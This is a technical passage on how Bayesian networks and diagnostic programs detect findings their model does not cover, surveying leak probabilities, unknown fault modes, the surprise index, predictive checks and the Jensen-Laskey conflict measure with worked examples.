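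Steele and Stefánsson object that the rule can also be wrong about the ratio. In one of their examples, a filmgoer knows that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. The filmgoer thinks easy language is more likely, because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and associates it with thrillers. Suppose the two genres seemed equally likely at first, the filmgoer now gives easy language an 80 percent chance, and thrillers make up 70 percent of easy films and 30 percent of difficult ones. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.6, although the filmgoer has only thought of a new way in which films differ.

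Another of their examples adds a possibility instead of subdividing the old ones. Someone's partner claims to be working late but is seen entering a friend's house, so that person suspects an affair. Another friend suggests that the partner and the friend may be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, because planning a party fits well with friendship.

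A defender of the rule could answer that the filmgoer should have drawn the conclusion earlier, but Steele and Stefánsson reply that the filmgoer could not have done so before thinking of language difficulty. A defender could also split the change into two steps, so that the new idea leaves the ratios unchanged and later learning alters them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that could count as learning. Even if the two-step account is acceptable, the rule would no longer determine the filmgoer's final probabilities.

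Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, on which the old probabilities stay the same if one assumes that the truth is among the old possibilities. In the clinic, A would keep its 98 percent among patients who have A or B. This rule fails for the filmgoer too. Easy and difficult films together cover all the old possibilities, so the probability of a thriller would have to stay at 50 percent. They leave open whether the rule holds when someone adds a wholly new possibility. Karni later worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general version of reverse Bayesianism, in which a discovery can also rule out possibilities that the person had taken seriously.

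These theories apply only after somebody has thought of the new possibility. When a program is in the middle of a case, there is usually nobody to suggest one, so engineers who wanted a catch-all had to choose its numbers in advance.

### "Other" states in MUNIN

MUNIN was a large Bayesian network for diagnosing nerve and muscle diseases. Its builders gave some variables an extra state called "other" and added some "other" variables to stand for unlisted causes. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990) explain the difference in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, using the example of a Mr Holmes's burglar alarm. An "other" state of the burglar variable could cover Holmes's mistress forgetting the code that switches the alarm off, while a separate "other" variable could cover lightning, floods and baseballs breaking the windows.

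The builders had to fill in the probability of each finding given "other". According to Jensen and colleagues, the builders fed the network conflicting data and adjusted the tables until "other" became probable when they thought it should. These probabilities therefore reflect the builders' idea of a conflict. A high probability for "other" might be a useful warning on cases like those used for tuning, but it is not an estimate of how often an unlisted disease causes such findings.

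Jensen and colleagues mention a claim that the method was fairly successful, but name three problems with it. First, the effects of "other" are hard to model without knowing what it stands for. Second, conflict is a property of the findings as a whole, but each "other" state responds only to evidence in its own part of the network, so two distant groups of findings might each look normal and still be incompatible. Third, the builders would have had to extend the network drastically to combine the local warnings into one.

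The remaining problem with "other" states is that they make the model's tables much larger. HUGIN, the software that ran MUNIN, groups variables into clusters and stores a table for each cluster, with an entry for every combination of its variables' states. A cluster of five variables with three states each needs 243 entries, or 1,024 if each variable also has an "other" state. The method is also hard to use with continuous variables, such as voltage. Jensen and colleagues preferred to leave the network unchanged and calculate a separate measure of conflict, which they tested on part of MUNIN.

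### Leak probabilities

Engineers can make room for unlisted causes much more cheaply if they do it for one effect at a time. A noisy-OR table describes an effect that several causes can produce independently. Each cause has a probability of producing the effect by itself, and the effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. The leak probability, $\lambda_0$, is the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. If $\lambda_i$ is the probability for listed cause $i$, then

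$$P(\text{no effect}) = (1-\lambda_0) \prod_{i\ \text{present}} (1-\lambda_i)$$

Suppose a burglary sets off Holmes's alarm 95 percent of the time, an earthquake does so 30 percent of the time, and the leak probability is 1 percent. If a burglary and an earthquake happen on the same day, the probability that the alarm stays silent is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.70, or about 3.5 percent. If neither happens, the alarm has a 1 percent chance of ringing. With ten causes, an ordinary table would need 1,024 probabilities, while the noisy-OR needs 11, one for each cause and one for the leak.

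The leak can greatly change a diagnosis. Suppose the daily chance of a burglary is 0.1 percent, the daily chance of an earthquake is 0.2 percent, and the alarm rings.

| Leak probability | Probability of a burglary, given the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 1% | 8% |

If the model allows no chance of the alarm sounding without a burglary or an earthquake, the program must attribute every alarm to one of them, however rare both are. Setting that chance, called the leak probability, to only 1 percent is enough to make an unlisted cause the most likely explanation.

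A leak can be measured, unlike the probabilities in MUNIN's "other" states. Holmes can count how often the alarm rings on days with no burglary or earthquake, without finding out what set it off. But the count covers only the unlisted causes that were active while he was counting.

Leaks work less well when one unlisted cause has several effects. Suppose a noisy-OR network gives rash, joint pain and swollen glands a leak probability of 2 percent each. If the leaks are independent, the predicted rate of all three symptoms together is eight per million among patients who have neither A nor B. But if 1 percent of these patients have disease C, which produces the combination half of the time, the actual rate is at least 5,000 per million. Jensen and colleagues had the same difficulty with MUNIN, where no local "other" state could represent a conflict that ran across the network.

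### Unknown faults in circuits

Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams designed a way for programs that diagnose electronic circuits to allow for unlisted faults. In model-based diagnosis, a program uses a description of how a device should work to predict its behaviour, compares the predictions with measurements, and looks for faults that would explain any difference. De Kleer and Williams gave each component several possible modes, such as working correctly or failing in a familiar way. They also included an "unknown" mode, which has a low prior probability and makes no prediction about what the component does.

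An inverter, for example, should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose its prior probabilities are 99 percent for working correctly, 0.6 percent for being stuck at 0, 0.3 percent for being stuck at 1 and 0.1 percent for an unknown fault. An engineer puts in a 0 and gets a 0 out. This rules out a working inverter and one stuck at 1. An inverter stuck at 0 would certainly give this result. An unknown fault predicts no particular output, so de Kleer and Williams's method treats all possible outputs as equally likely and gives this result a probability of one half. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the result gives 0.006 × 1 for "stuck at 0" and 0.001 × 0.5 for "unknown", which rescale to about 92 percent and 8 percent.

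The engineer then puts in a 1 and gets a 1 out. This rules out "stuck at 0", leaving only the unknown mode. The inverter may have a short circuit that passes its input straight through. The program can recommend replacing the inverter, even though its model doesn't describe this fault. Without the unknown mode, it would have had no explanation left, or diagnosed a fault in a healthy component elsewhere in the circuit.

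The equal probabilities are a convention that fills the gap Barnard complained about. The convention does little harm here because a working inverter's input determines its output, so a single wrong output rules out the working mode whatever numbers the program uses for the unknown mode. It matters more in medicine, since few symptoms rule out a disease completely and the result depends on comparing small probabilities. The unknown mode covers only faults in components the program knows about. A drop of solder joining two wires is not a fault in any component, so a program that takes the wiring diagram for granted may diagnose faults in parts that work.

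### Listing the exceptions

Leaks and unknown modes allow for exceptions without identifying them, while a rebuttal specifies a particular exception. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into six parts. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners. The "unless" clause is the rebuttal, a condition under which the conclusion does not follow. If a rule holds with 90 percent probability, the other 10 percent covers all the exceptions nobody has written down. When a program's builders list some of them as rebuttals, the program can detect when one occurs.

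Cohen used exceptions to handle conflicting evidence in *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (2013; work first presented in 1989). Suppose one source gives three hypotheses probabilities of 99, 1 and 0 percent, and another gives them 0, 1 and 99. Multiplying the figures and rescaling them makes the middle hypothesis certain, although both sources rated it very unlikely. Cohen argues that most people would find this conclusion premature and look for a reason for the conflict.

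His program, the Non-Monotonic Probabilist, supported a system for intelligence analysts. Non-monotonic reasoning allows new information to overturn earlier conclusions. The analyst enters the normal interpretation of each piece of evidence along with a list of exceptions. Without direct evidence, the program assumes that the exceptions are false until lines of argument conflict. It then calculates how severe the conflict is and how much each assumption contributes to it. The analyst can drop an assumption, collect more information, add new exceptions or lower an earlier degree of belief.

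An interviewer produces the list by asking the analyst to imagine an infallible crystal ball that shows the evidence is true but the conclusion is false. The analyst has to explain how that could be. The crystal ball then rules out that explanation, and the analyst has to think of another. One analyst gave a conclusion a probability of 1.0, then produced eight exceptions with an average probability of 0.31. If the exceptions were independent and each would defeat the conclusion, the chance that none held would be about 5 percent at most. Either the analyst had been badly overconfident or the exercise made exceptions seem more likely than they were, and one interview isn't enough to tell which.

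A list of exceptions can also protect a wrong model. In an example from Cohen, an analyst is 90 percent sure that the enemy plans to attack, but sees no artillery moving up. The analyst had put the chance of seeing none at 20 percent if an attack was planned and 80 percent if not, so belief in the attack should fall to 69 percent. But the analyst may decide that the artillery is unavailable or well hidden and revise those two chances to 40 and 60 percent. If the analyst also becomes more confident in the earlier signs of an attack and raises the initial belief from 90 to 99 percent, belief after seeing no artillery is still about 99 percent. Both sets of numbers are consistent with the laws of probability. Cohen expects that as excuses accumulate, the analyst may see that giving up the hypothesis would be simpler, but does not say how many excuses are too many.

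### The missing necklace

Laskey's 1990 paper describes the Probabilistic Reasoning Environment, in which a program builds its Bayesian network as it goes, using arguments with Toulmin's six parts. Three of the parts supply the network's variables and probabilities. The other three record where the argument came from and what could defeat it, so that the program can revise it later. Laskey's example is a robot called Prescilla, whose favourite necklace has disappeared.

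| Slot | Toulmin's example | Prescilla's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Harry was born in Bermuda | The necklace is missing |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The maid took it |
| Qualifier | "Presumably" | A number for the strength of the argument |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | A pointer to stored knowledge about maids who steal |
| Backing | The nationality laws | Pointers to more general knowledge about theft and missing things |
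| Rebuttals | Both parents were foreigners | Someone else took it, or Prescilla misplaced it |

Prescilla, a robot, suspects the maid of taking a missing necklace because the maid cleaned the house the day before. Prescilla rarely misplaces things, so it records the possibility that it misplaced the necklace as a rebuttal and does not explore it. Then a co-worker who employs the same maid says that she is honest. This conflicts with the first argument strongly enough for Prescilla to reconsider the model. It still doubts that it misplaced the necklace, so it looks only for other people who might have taken it. It remembers that the children were playing in the room and adds them to the network. Prescilla then suspects the maid less, because the children could have taken the necklace instead.

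Laskey distinguishes four levels of exception by how hard they are to find. Explicit exceptions are in the rebuttal slot, and the program detects at once if one occurs. The program considered implicit exceptions while building the argument but did not list them, and it can recover them by following the warrant. It has never listed background exceptions but could find them by searching further through the backing. Embedded exceptions are not represented in the knowledge base. A magpie at the window would be an embedded exception if nothing in Prescilla's knowledge connected birds with missing jewellery.

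Listing every exception would take too much work, so under this design the program will sometimes miss implicit and background ones. Laskey suggests looking first for exceptions that were likely beforehand, that would change the conclusion most, or that are easiest to check. The paper sets out a framework and does not report tests of a working system.

The necklace story also shows how such a search can go wrong. At the start, Prescilla sets aside the possibility that it misplaced the necklace, because it is confident in its own tidiness. The search relies on the same confidence, so the robot never checks that possibility. It can add the children only because it already remembers them being in the room. The clinic's program had no rebuttal to check and no pointer to follow, because disease C was an embedded exception. The only sign of the disease in the program's calculations was the low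 probability of the findings.

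## Whether improbable evidence is a reason to doubt the model

A low probability is not by itself a reason to doubt the model, because when there are many findings, every combination of them is improbable. Laskey illustrates this with a weighted coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most likely result of ten tosses is ten heads, but its probability is only 0.9^10, or about 0.35. For a hundred tosses, the most likely result is still all heads, with a probability of about 0.00003. A program that doubted its model whenever the probability of the findings fell below a fixed threshold would doubt it in every case with enough findings, so it needs something other than a fixed threshold to compare that probability with.

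### Improbable compared with what

In 1976 J. D. F. Habbema, writing about the diagnosis of combinations of diseases, proposed a comparison with the other findings the model could have produced. As Jensen and colleagues describe it, his surprise index adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that are no more probable than the one observed:

$$S(e) = \sum_{e' :\, P^a(e') \le P^a(e)} P^a(e')$$

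A low index means that nearly everything else the model might have produced was more probable. Habbema suggested flagging evidence whose index falls below a threshold of between 1 and 10 percent. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, an alarm rings while a seismometer shows no movement. This evidence has an index of 3 percent, so whether it is flagged depends on where in that range the threshold is set. If the model is correct, a threshold of 1 percent produces false alarms in at most 1 percent of cases, but it does not limit how often a wrong model goes undetected.

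Laskey's 1990 paper suggested dividing the probability of the findings by its expected value, which is the average probability of the findings the model would produce:

$$R(e) = \frac{P^a(e)}{\sum_{e'} P^a(e')^2}$$

Improbable evidence is a warning when its probability under the model is far below the average probability of outcomes drawn from that model, so that the ratio of the first to the second is far below 1. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) explains that Warren Weaver proposed the inverse of this ratio in 1948 as an index to separate surprising events from merely rare ones. For example, every sequence of ten fair coin tosses is rare, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, but none is surprising by this measure because all the sequences are equally probable and the ratio is always 1.

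Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, yields a measure of conflict as a by-product. Each source of evidence spreads a total belief of 1 over sets of possibilities, and it can leave some belief uncommitted by assigning it to the set of all of them. To combine two sources, a program multiplies each belief from one by each belief from the other and gives the product to the possibilities that the two sets share. Some pairs of sets share nothing, and the products from those pairs add up to the conflict:

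$$K = \sum_{X \cap Y = \varnothing} m_1(X)\, m_2(Y)$$

The program discards the conflict, $K$, and rescales the rest. If one test puts 0.8 on disease A and another puts 0.7 on disease B, with the remainder uncommitted, $K$ is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. In Cohen's example, two sources both rate a hypothesis very unlikely, but $K$ is 0.9999, and rescaling the remaining 0.0001 makes the hypothesis certain.

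Laskey, Cohen and Martin suggested in 1989 that a program should revise its model when the conflict, $K$, gets too high, but they did not give a threshold. Laskey later observed that a Bayesian model is a special case of Dempster-Shafer theory in which $1-K$ is the probability of the findings. Any long list of findings has a low probability, so $K$ is close to 1 whether or not the model is right.

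The table applies all three measures to ten tosses of Laskey's coin.

| Result | Probability of the exact sequence | Surprise index | Ratio to expected probability | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.35 | 100% | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| One tail | 0.039 | 65% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Two tails | 0.0043 | 26% | 0.031 | 0.996 |
| Three tails | 0.00048 | 7% | 0.0035 | 0.9995 |
| Four tails | 0.000053 | 1.3% | 0.00039 | 0.99995 |

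Two or more tails turn up in about a quarter of runs, yet the ratio for a sequence with two tails is only 0.03. The problem grows with the number of findings. In a hundred tosses, ten tails is an ordinary result, with a surprise index of 55 percent, but its ratio is about 3 in a million. The ratios are this low because a few sequences with hardly any tails are so much more probable than the rest that they dominate the average.

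As a substitute for Laskey's exact formula, the ratio also exaggerates the case against the model. Its inverse is a likelihood ratio that uses the model's own average in place of the missing term. For ten tosses that average is 0.137. No rival could give each of the 1,024 possible sequences that probability, because the total would be about 141 instead of 1. A designer would therefore need a different threshold for each number of findings.

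In the clinic, both the index and the ratio separate the two patients who received the same diagnosis. For the patient with the rash, joint pain and swollen glands, the index is 0.02 percent and the ratio is 0.0003. For the patient with the cough, headache and fever, the index is at least 18 percent, because the sum includes the probability of the findings themselves. But neither measure can distinguish the unlisted disease C from a rare case of A.

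Jensen and colleagues rejected the surprise index because it requires too much computation. Each additional yes-or-no finding doubles the number of combinations, so 20 findings have over a million and 50 have over a quadrillion. Laskey thought both the index and the ratio appeared intractable for the networks then in use. This objection to the index is now much weaker, because a program can estimate the sum instead of computing it exactly. It can generate 10,000 imaginary patients from the network's own tables and count how many have findings no more probable than the real patient's. For an index near 1 percent, the typical error is a tenth of a percentage point. The program still has to calculate a probability for each imaginary patient, which is practical if the network is fast.

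Deciding what counts as an outcome is harder. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, the index for the exact sequence is 100 percent, since all sequences are equally probable. If the program counts heads instead, the index is 0.2 percent. For the weighted coin, a hundred heads in a row is the most probable sequence, so the index is again 100 percent, although a run with no tails should happen only about three times in 100,000. For related reasons, neural networks that estimate the probability of images can rate unfamiliar ones as highly probable. An out-of-scope case may not be improbable under the model, so these measures miss some failures however low the threshold for false alarms.

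### The likelihood principle

The surprise index depends on findings that did not occur, which many Bayesian statisticians regard as a mistake. According to the likelihood principle, data provide information about a set of hypotheses only through the probability that each hypothesis gives to the observed data.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) discusses the standard kind of case. Suppose one person tosses a coin 12 times and gets three tails, the last on the final toss. Another tosses until the third tail, which also comes on the twelfth toss. The two sequences are equally probable under any hypothesis about the coin, so Bayes' rule leads both people to the same conclusion. But if they test whether the coin is fair, the surprise index is 15 percent for the number of tails in 12 tosses and 3 percent for the number of tosses needed for three tails. At a threshold of 5 percent,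 only the second person would doubt that the coin is fair, because the two had different plans for when to stop. Box considers the difference appropriate, since the two experiments could have produced different results.

Orthodox Bayesians also hold that a hypothesis can be rejected only in favour of a rival. Findings that are improbable under a model may support it if they are even more improbable under its rival. Laskey (2013), in *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning*, adds that decision-makers usually want to know how strongly to believe a hypothesis. A classical test measures only how often a result so extreme would occur if the hypothesis were correct. The statistician Mark Schervish concluded that such tests "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework", and that anyone who takes other models seriously should add them to the models being compared and compute their probabilities.

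Box answers that this method works only if the investigator can list every possible model in advance. He imagines three models whose probabilities after seeing the data are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks almost certain. But a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, might be a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Including it would reduce the third model's probability to about 0.001. Checking how well the third model predicted the data could have exposed the problem before anyone thought of the fourth, and the pattern of errors might have suggested what the fourth was.

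The orthodox side is right that a surprise index of 1 percent doesn't mean the model has a 1 percent chance of being correct, and no other probability for the model follows from the index either. But a program can use the index to decide when to look for a rival model, which is a different question from how much to believe one. Schervish's advice to enlarge the list of models doesn't much help a program that has none to add.

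### Checking a model against its own predictions

Box had set out his theory in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He argued that science requires two kinds of inference. Estimation assumes that the model is right and works out what the data imply. Criticism asks whether the data could plausibly have come from the model. If $\theta$ stands for whatever the model leaves uncertain, such as the patient's disease, the joint probability contains what both kinds need:

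$$P(\theta, e) = P(\theta \mid e)\,P(e)$$

Estimation requires only the posterior, $P(\theta \mid e)$, but checking whether the model fits requires $P(e)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, because the posterior holds no information about fit. Box compares $P(e)$ with the probabilities of the results that did not occur, using the same formula as Habbema's index. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check because the predictions come from the model before it is updated on the data.

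In Box's example, an investigator expects about 20 percent of trials to succeed, with as much confidence as 20 earlier trials would justify, and then runs ten more. Three successes would be unremarkable. (Box gives an index of 0.42, although his formula yields 0.49.) Eight successes would have an index of only 0.0013, and the posterior estimate would be 40 percent, a compromise far from both the expected 20 percent and the observed 80 percent. Without a check, the investigator would see no sign of this conflict in the calculation. Box intended the check as a rough way to tell which oddities were worth pursuing, not as a formal test with a fixed cut-off.

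Other Bayesians came to similar views. Rubin (1984) argued in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* that an applied Bayesian's tools should include calculations of how often a model would produce particular results. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) went further in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, comparing good Bayesian practice to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers make bold conjectures and try to refute them. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) describes their alliance as intriguing because Shalizi is critical of Bayesian methods.

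Gelman and Shalizi assume that every model in social science is false. When none of the listed possibilities is true, under fairly general conditions the posterior settles, as data accumulate, on whichever is closest to the truth as measured by likelihood, and that one may still be far away. If two are equally close, the posterior can swing between them forever.

Their example of a useful refutation is Gelman's research with Gary King on redrawing American electoral districts. In the usual model, redrawing shifted the advantage towards one party by the same amount everywhere. When Gelman and King plotted the data, they saw that earlier bias predicted later bias much more strongly in states that had kept their old boundaries. They did not yet have a rival model. Guided by the graph, they developed one in which the effect could vary, and found that redrawing mainly reduced the existing bias,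 whichever party it favoured.

This is good evidence that people can reject a model before they have another, but weaker support for automatic alarms. Gelman and King had data from many elections and could judge by eye which departures from the model mattered, whereas the clinic's program has one patient and a few findings. Gelman and Shalizi also concede that tail probabilities such as the surprise index can greatly overstate the evidence against a hypothesis. With enough data, a check will detect some fault in any model, so they ask whether the fault is bad enough to invalidate the conclusions.

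### Using the data twice

Prior predictive checks work poorly when the prior is vague. If Box's investigator had considered every success rate equally likely, each result from zero to ten successes would have had a probability of 1 in 11, and none would have been surprising. Gelman and Shalizi prefer posterior predictive checks, which first fit the model to the data and then ask whether the fitted model would produce similar data:

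$$P(e^{\text{rep}} \mid e) = \sum_{\theta} P(e^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid e)$$

Here $e^{\text{rep}}$ is an imaginary repetition of the data. For a continuous quantity such as a success rate, an integral replaces the sum. The statistician draws a value of $\theta$ from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size, and repeats this many times. The statistician then chooses a summary $T$, such as the number of successes or the largest error, and finds the share of simulated data sets in which $T$ exceeds its value in the real data. A very small share suggests that the model cannot account for that feature of the data.

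Critics object that this procedure uses the data twice, to fit the model and then to test it. In Box's example, the model's prior probability of eight or more successes was 0.13 percent. After the model is updated on the eight successes, that probability rises to 2.6 percent. At a threshold of 1 percent, only the prior check would raise an alarm. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* reviews this literature and describes posterior checks as conservative, meaning that they give false alarms less often than their nominal rate but usually miss more failures.

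The same review covers several proposed repairs. One removes the information in $T$ from the data before fitting the model, but the result is often difficult to compute. Another repeats the whole simulation to see how the check behaves when the model is correct, which is slow and doesn't work with some vague priors. Statisticians can also hold back part of the data for the test. Node-splitting applies this idea to networks. It makes two copies of a variable, estimates each copy from a separate part of the evidence, and tests whether the copies agree.

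In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman replies that the low power of a posterior check is not a fault. If the fitted model always reproduces some feature of the data, the model fits in that respect, and the check correctly shows this. In *Comment* (2008), he also rejects the goal of wrongly discarding a true model at a fixed rate, because he does not expect any model to be true. He sees a check as a way to explore how the model and the data differ. That reply suits a statistician who will look at several features and think about each. An unattended program needs an alarm that sounds at a known rate, so the check's conservatism is a real drawback there.

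In the clinic, however, using the findings twice helps distinguish a rare disease on the program's list from one that is missing, an advantage this debate tends to obscure. Suppose the list included disease C, with a prior of 1 percent. The combination of rash, joint pain and swollen glands would have a probability of about 0.5 percent and a surprise index no higher than 2 percent, so a prior check could easily raise an alarm. But these findings make C 96 percent probable, and half of patients with C have the combination, so a posterior check would give it a probability of about 48 percent and raise no alarm. With only A and B on the list, the posterior check gives the combination a probability of 0.04 percent, because neither disease explains it.

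A posterior check can therefore avoid flagging a patient whose rare disease is in the model, while still flagging one whose disease is missing from it. However, it would give a false alarm for a patient with A who happened to have these symptoms.

Gelman and Shalizi point out that the statisticians who argue over these methods all want to be able to reject a Bayesian model without first specifying an alternative. They disagree about the most convenient and informative way to do so.

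### Checking an approximation

Laskey's position lies between Box's and the orthodox one. In *Conflict and Surprise*, she accepts the likelihood principle but applies it to the agent's "true" model, the beliefs the agent would hold after thinking through the larger world. The fixed model only approximates those beliefs. Findings that did not occur may therefore be relevant to whether the approximation is still good enough, even if they would be irrelevant to an agent who could use the full beliefs directly.

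*Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* describes its approach as neither classical nor traditionally Bayesian. It interprets probabilities as degrees of belief, which classical statisticians reject, but uses a test similar to theirs because it takes little computation to measure how well the approximation still holds. After a bad result, the system can devote more effort to alternative models, use the result to guide its search, or ask a human operator for help.

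This is a convincing answer to the likelihood-principle objection. Someone with a complete set of hypotheses about the coin, and a prior for each, would not need a surprise index. The clinic's program has no such set, and its designers want to know when the shortcut they chose has stopped working. Because the orthodox rule covers only what an ideal reasoner should believe, they cannot use it to decide when a limited reasoner should stop relying on a simplification.

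Laskey's argument allows such checks but does not determine which one to use. Someone who tests whether a coin is fair by counting heads already suspects that it might favour one side, and would not notice if it strictly alternated between heads and tails. Gelman and Shalizi advise choosing a summary that is sensitive to the errors that would do the most damage. The choice of what to measure therefore reflects some idea of how the model might fail, even when nobody has to assign that failure a probability.

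## Testing the model against a deliberately simple rival

A program can use a straw model in place of the alternative that Laskey's exact formula needs. Nobody believes the straw model, but it is easy to compute and should fit the findings better than the main model when the main model fails. Laskey introduced the idea in *Conflict and Surprise*, partly to explain a measure that Jensen and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Their measure uses a very simple rival that treats the findings as unrelated to one another.

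### The conflict measure

A disease or a fault usually produces several signs together, so seeing one sign should make the others more likely. Jensen and colleagues reasoned that if the model covers a case and the data are correct, the findings should be more probable together than they would be if they were independent. They defined the conflict among findings $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ as

$$\text{conf}(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \log_2 \frac{P^a(x_1) \times \cdots \times P^a(x_n)}{P^a(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}$$

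The numerator is the product of the findings' separate probabilities, and the denominator is their joint probability in the model. A score of 0 means the findings are exactly as probable together as they would be if they were independent. Each additional point doubles the ratio in favour of independence. A negative score means the findings are more probable together than they would be if they were independent.

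In their example, Mr Holmes has added a seismometer to his burglar alarm. It reads 0 for no vibration, 1 for small vibrations from an earthquake or a passing car, and 2 for larger ones, such as someone walking around the house. In Holmes's model, the seismometer reads 0 on 97 percent of occasions when there is no burglar or earthquake, on 1 percent when there is one or the other, and never when there are both. One afternoon Dr Watson phones to say that the alarm is ringing, and Holmes sees that the seismometer reads 0. Updating the network gives new probabilities for a burglary and an earthquake, but these don't show that anything is wrong. The conflict measure does, with a score of 4.5. The two findings would be about 23 times more probable together if they had nothing to do with each other. (Their surprise index, 3 percent, also suggests a problem.)

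Unlike the surprise index, the conflict measure takes almost no extra computation. Before the case begins, the network already stores the individual probability of each possible finding. HUGIN, the software that Jensen and colleagues used, updates its tables by multiplying in the findings and then rescaling them to add up to 1. The rescaling factor gives the joint probability of the findings. Software without this feature can get the same number by entering the findings one at a time and multiplying together the probability of each, given the ones before it.

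The measure also splits into parts. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ come from one area of the network and $u$ and $v$ from another, then

$$\text{conf}(x,y,z,u,v) = \text{conf}(xyz,\,uv) + \text{conf}(x,y,z) + \text{conf}(u,v)$$

where $xyz$ and $uv$ each count as a single combined finding. The equation holds because the joint probability of each group appears once on the top of a fraction and once on the bottom, and cancels. HUGIN passes evidence from cluster to cluster through the network, so it can compute the conflict between streams of evidence wherever they meet. Jensen and colleagues call this the local conflict, and the total for all the findings that have reached that point the global conflict. This solves a problem with MUNIN's "other" states, which could not detect a clash between distant parts of the network.

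### A wrong value in MUNIN

Jensen and colleagues tested the measure on the part of MUNIN that covers one muscle of the thumb. They asked the model's builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of findings from a healthy patient. They expected a low score but got 23.3. Using the local scores, they traced the conflict to one cluster of variables and came to suspect the findings entered at two others. When they asked Andreassen, he realised he had given them the wrong value for one of these findings, an amplitude of 200 microvolts instead of 540. Correcting it lowered the total score to −1.5, and none of the partial scores was above 0.

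They then entered typical findings for a patient with a moderate muscle disease and got large negative scores, as they should have. They also combined a healthy patient's findings with the hypothesis that the patient had the disease. The hypothesis was compatible with a couple of the normal findings but conflicted strongly with the full set. A doctor could use the measure this way to test a suspected diagnosis before accepting it.

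The wrong amplitude is good evidence that the measure can find a data error, especially since nobody had planted it. But it was a single error, and the person who recognised it had built the model. No patient in the trial had a disease missing from MUNIN. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish faulty data from a case it does not cover.

### Explaining a conflict away

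A rare case that the model covers can also produce a high score. Suppose Holmes's model includes a flood that has a probability of one in 1,000 and could set off the alarm without shaking the house. The conflict between the alarm and the seismometer is still 4.5, because a flood is too rare to make the combination much more probable.

Jensen and colleagues provide a test for such cases. If $e$ stands for the findings and $H$ for a possible explanation, the program can calculate what the conflict would be if $H$ were a finding too:

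$$\text{conf}(e, H) = \text{conf}(e) - \log_2 \frac{P^a(H \mid e)}{P^a(H)}$$

If the last term is larger than the original conflict, the new score is negative, which means that $H$ can explain the conflict away. For the flood, the term is 5.6, so adding the flood to the findings would lower the score from 4.5 to −1.1. The program can run this check for every state of every variable, so nobody has to think of the flood first.

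An explanation can pass the test and still be unlikely. A value of 5.6 means that the flood has become almost 50 times more probable, but this raises its probability only from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. An event with a prior of one in a million could pass with the same value and still have a probability of only one in 20,000. The test is better at ruling explanations out. An explanation with a prior of 10 percent can become at most ten times more probable, a gain of 3.3 points, so it could never explain away a conflict of 4.5.

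Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, which raises the probability of a flood to 84 percent. When a program finds a rare explanation, Laskey recommends that it also look for further evidence that would be likely if the explanation were true and unlikely otherwise. She adds that rare cases deserve attention even when the model covers them, because its builders may have modelled them less carefully. The test doesn't help with disease C in the clinic's two-disease model, because the program can only try explanations already in the network.

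### How high is too high

Jensen and colleagues treated any positive score as a sign of possible conflict, but said they did not yet understand what particular values meant. Laskey showed that zero is a poor threshold. In her counterexample, two findings can each take three values. Five of the nine combinations have a probability of 0.11 each, and the other four have a probability of 0.1125 each. The first five are slightly less probable than they would be if the findings were independent, so each has a positive score. A correct model would therefore produce a positive score 55 percent of the time.

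These scores are tiny, however, and the highest is 0.03. Laskey also proved that the average score is never positive when the model is correct:

$$E[\text{conf}] = -\sum_{e} P^a(e)\, \log_2 \frac{P^a(e)}{P^a(x_1) \times \cdots \times P^a(x_n)}$$

Without its minus sign, the right-hand side is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The average conflict is therefore zero if the findings are independent in the model, and grows more negative the more strongly they depend on one another.

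To find out how high a score has to be before it means something, Laskey generalised the measure. The product of separate probabilities is itself a model of the findings, and any other straw model $P^s$ can take its place:

$$c_s(e) = \log_2 \frac{P^s(e)}{P^a(e)}$$

She proved that if the main model is correct, the probability of a score of $K$ or more is at most $2^{-K}$, whatever the straw model. The proof is short. Collect all the possible findings that would score at least $K$. For each of them, the straw model's probability is at least $2^K$ times the main model's. The straw model's probabilities for these findings can't add up to more than 1, because they are part of a distribution that adds up to 1. So

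$$1 \;\ge \sum_{e:\,c_s(e) \ge K} P^s(e) \;\ge\; 2^K \sum_{e:\,c_s(e) \ge K} P^a(e)$$

The sum on the right is the probability, under the main model, that the score is at least $K$. Dividing both sides by $2^K$ gives the result.

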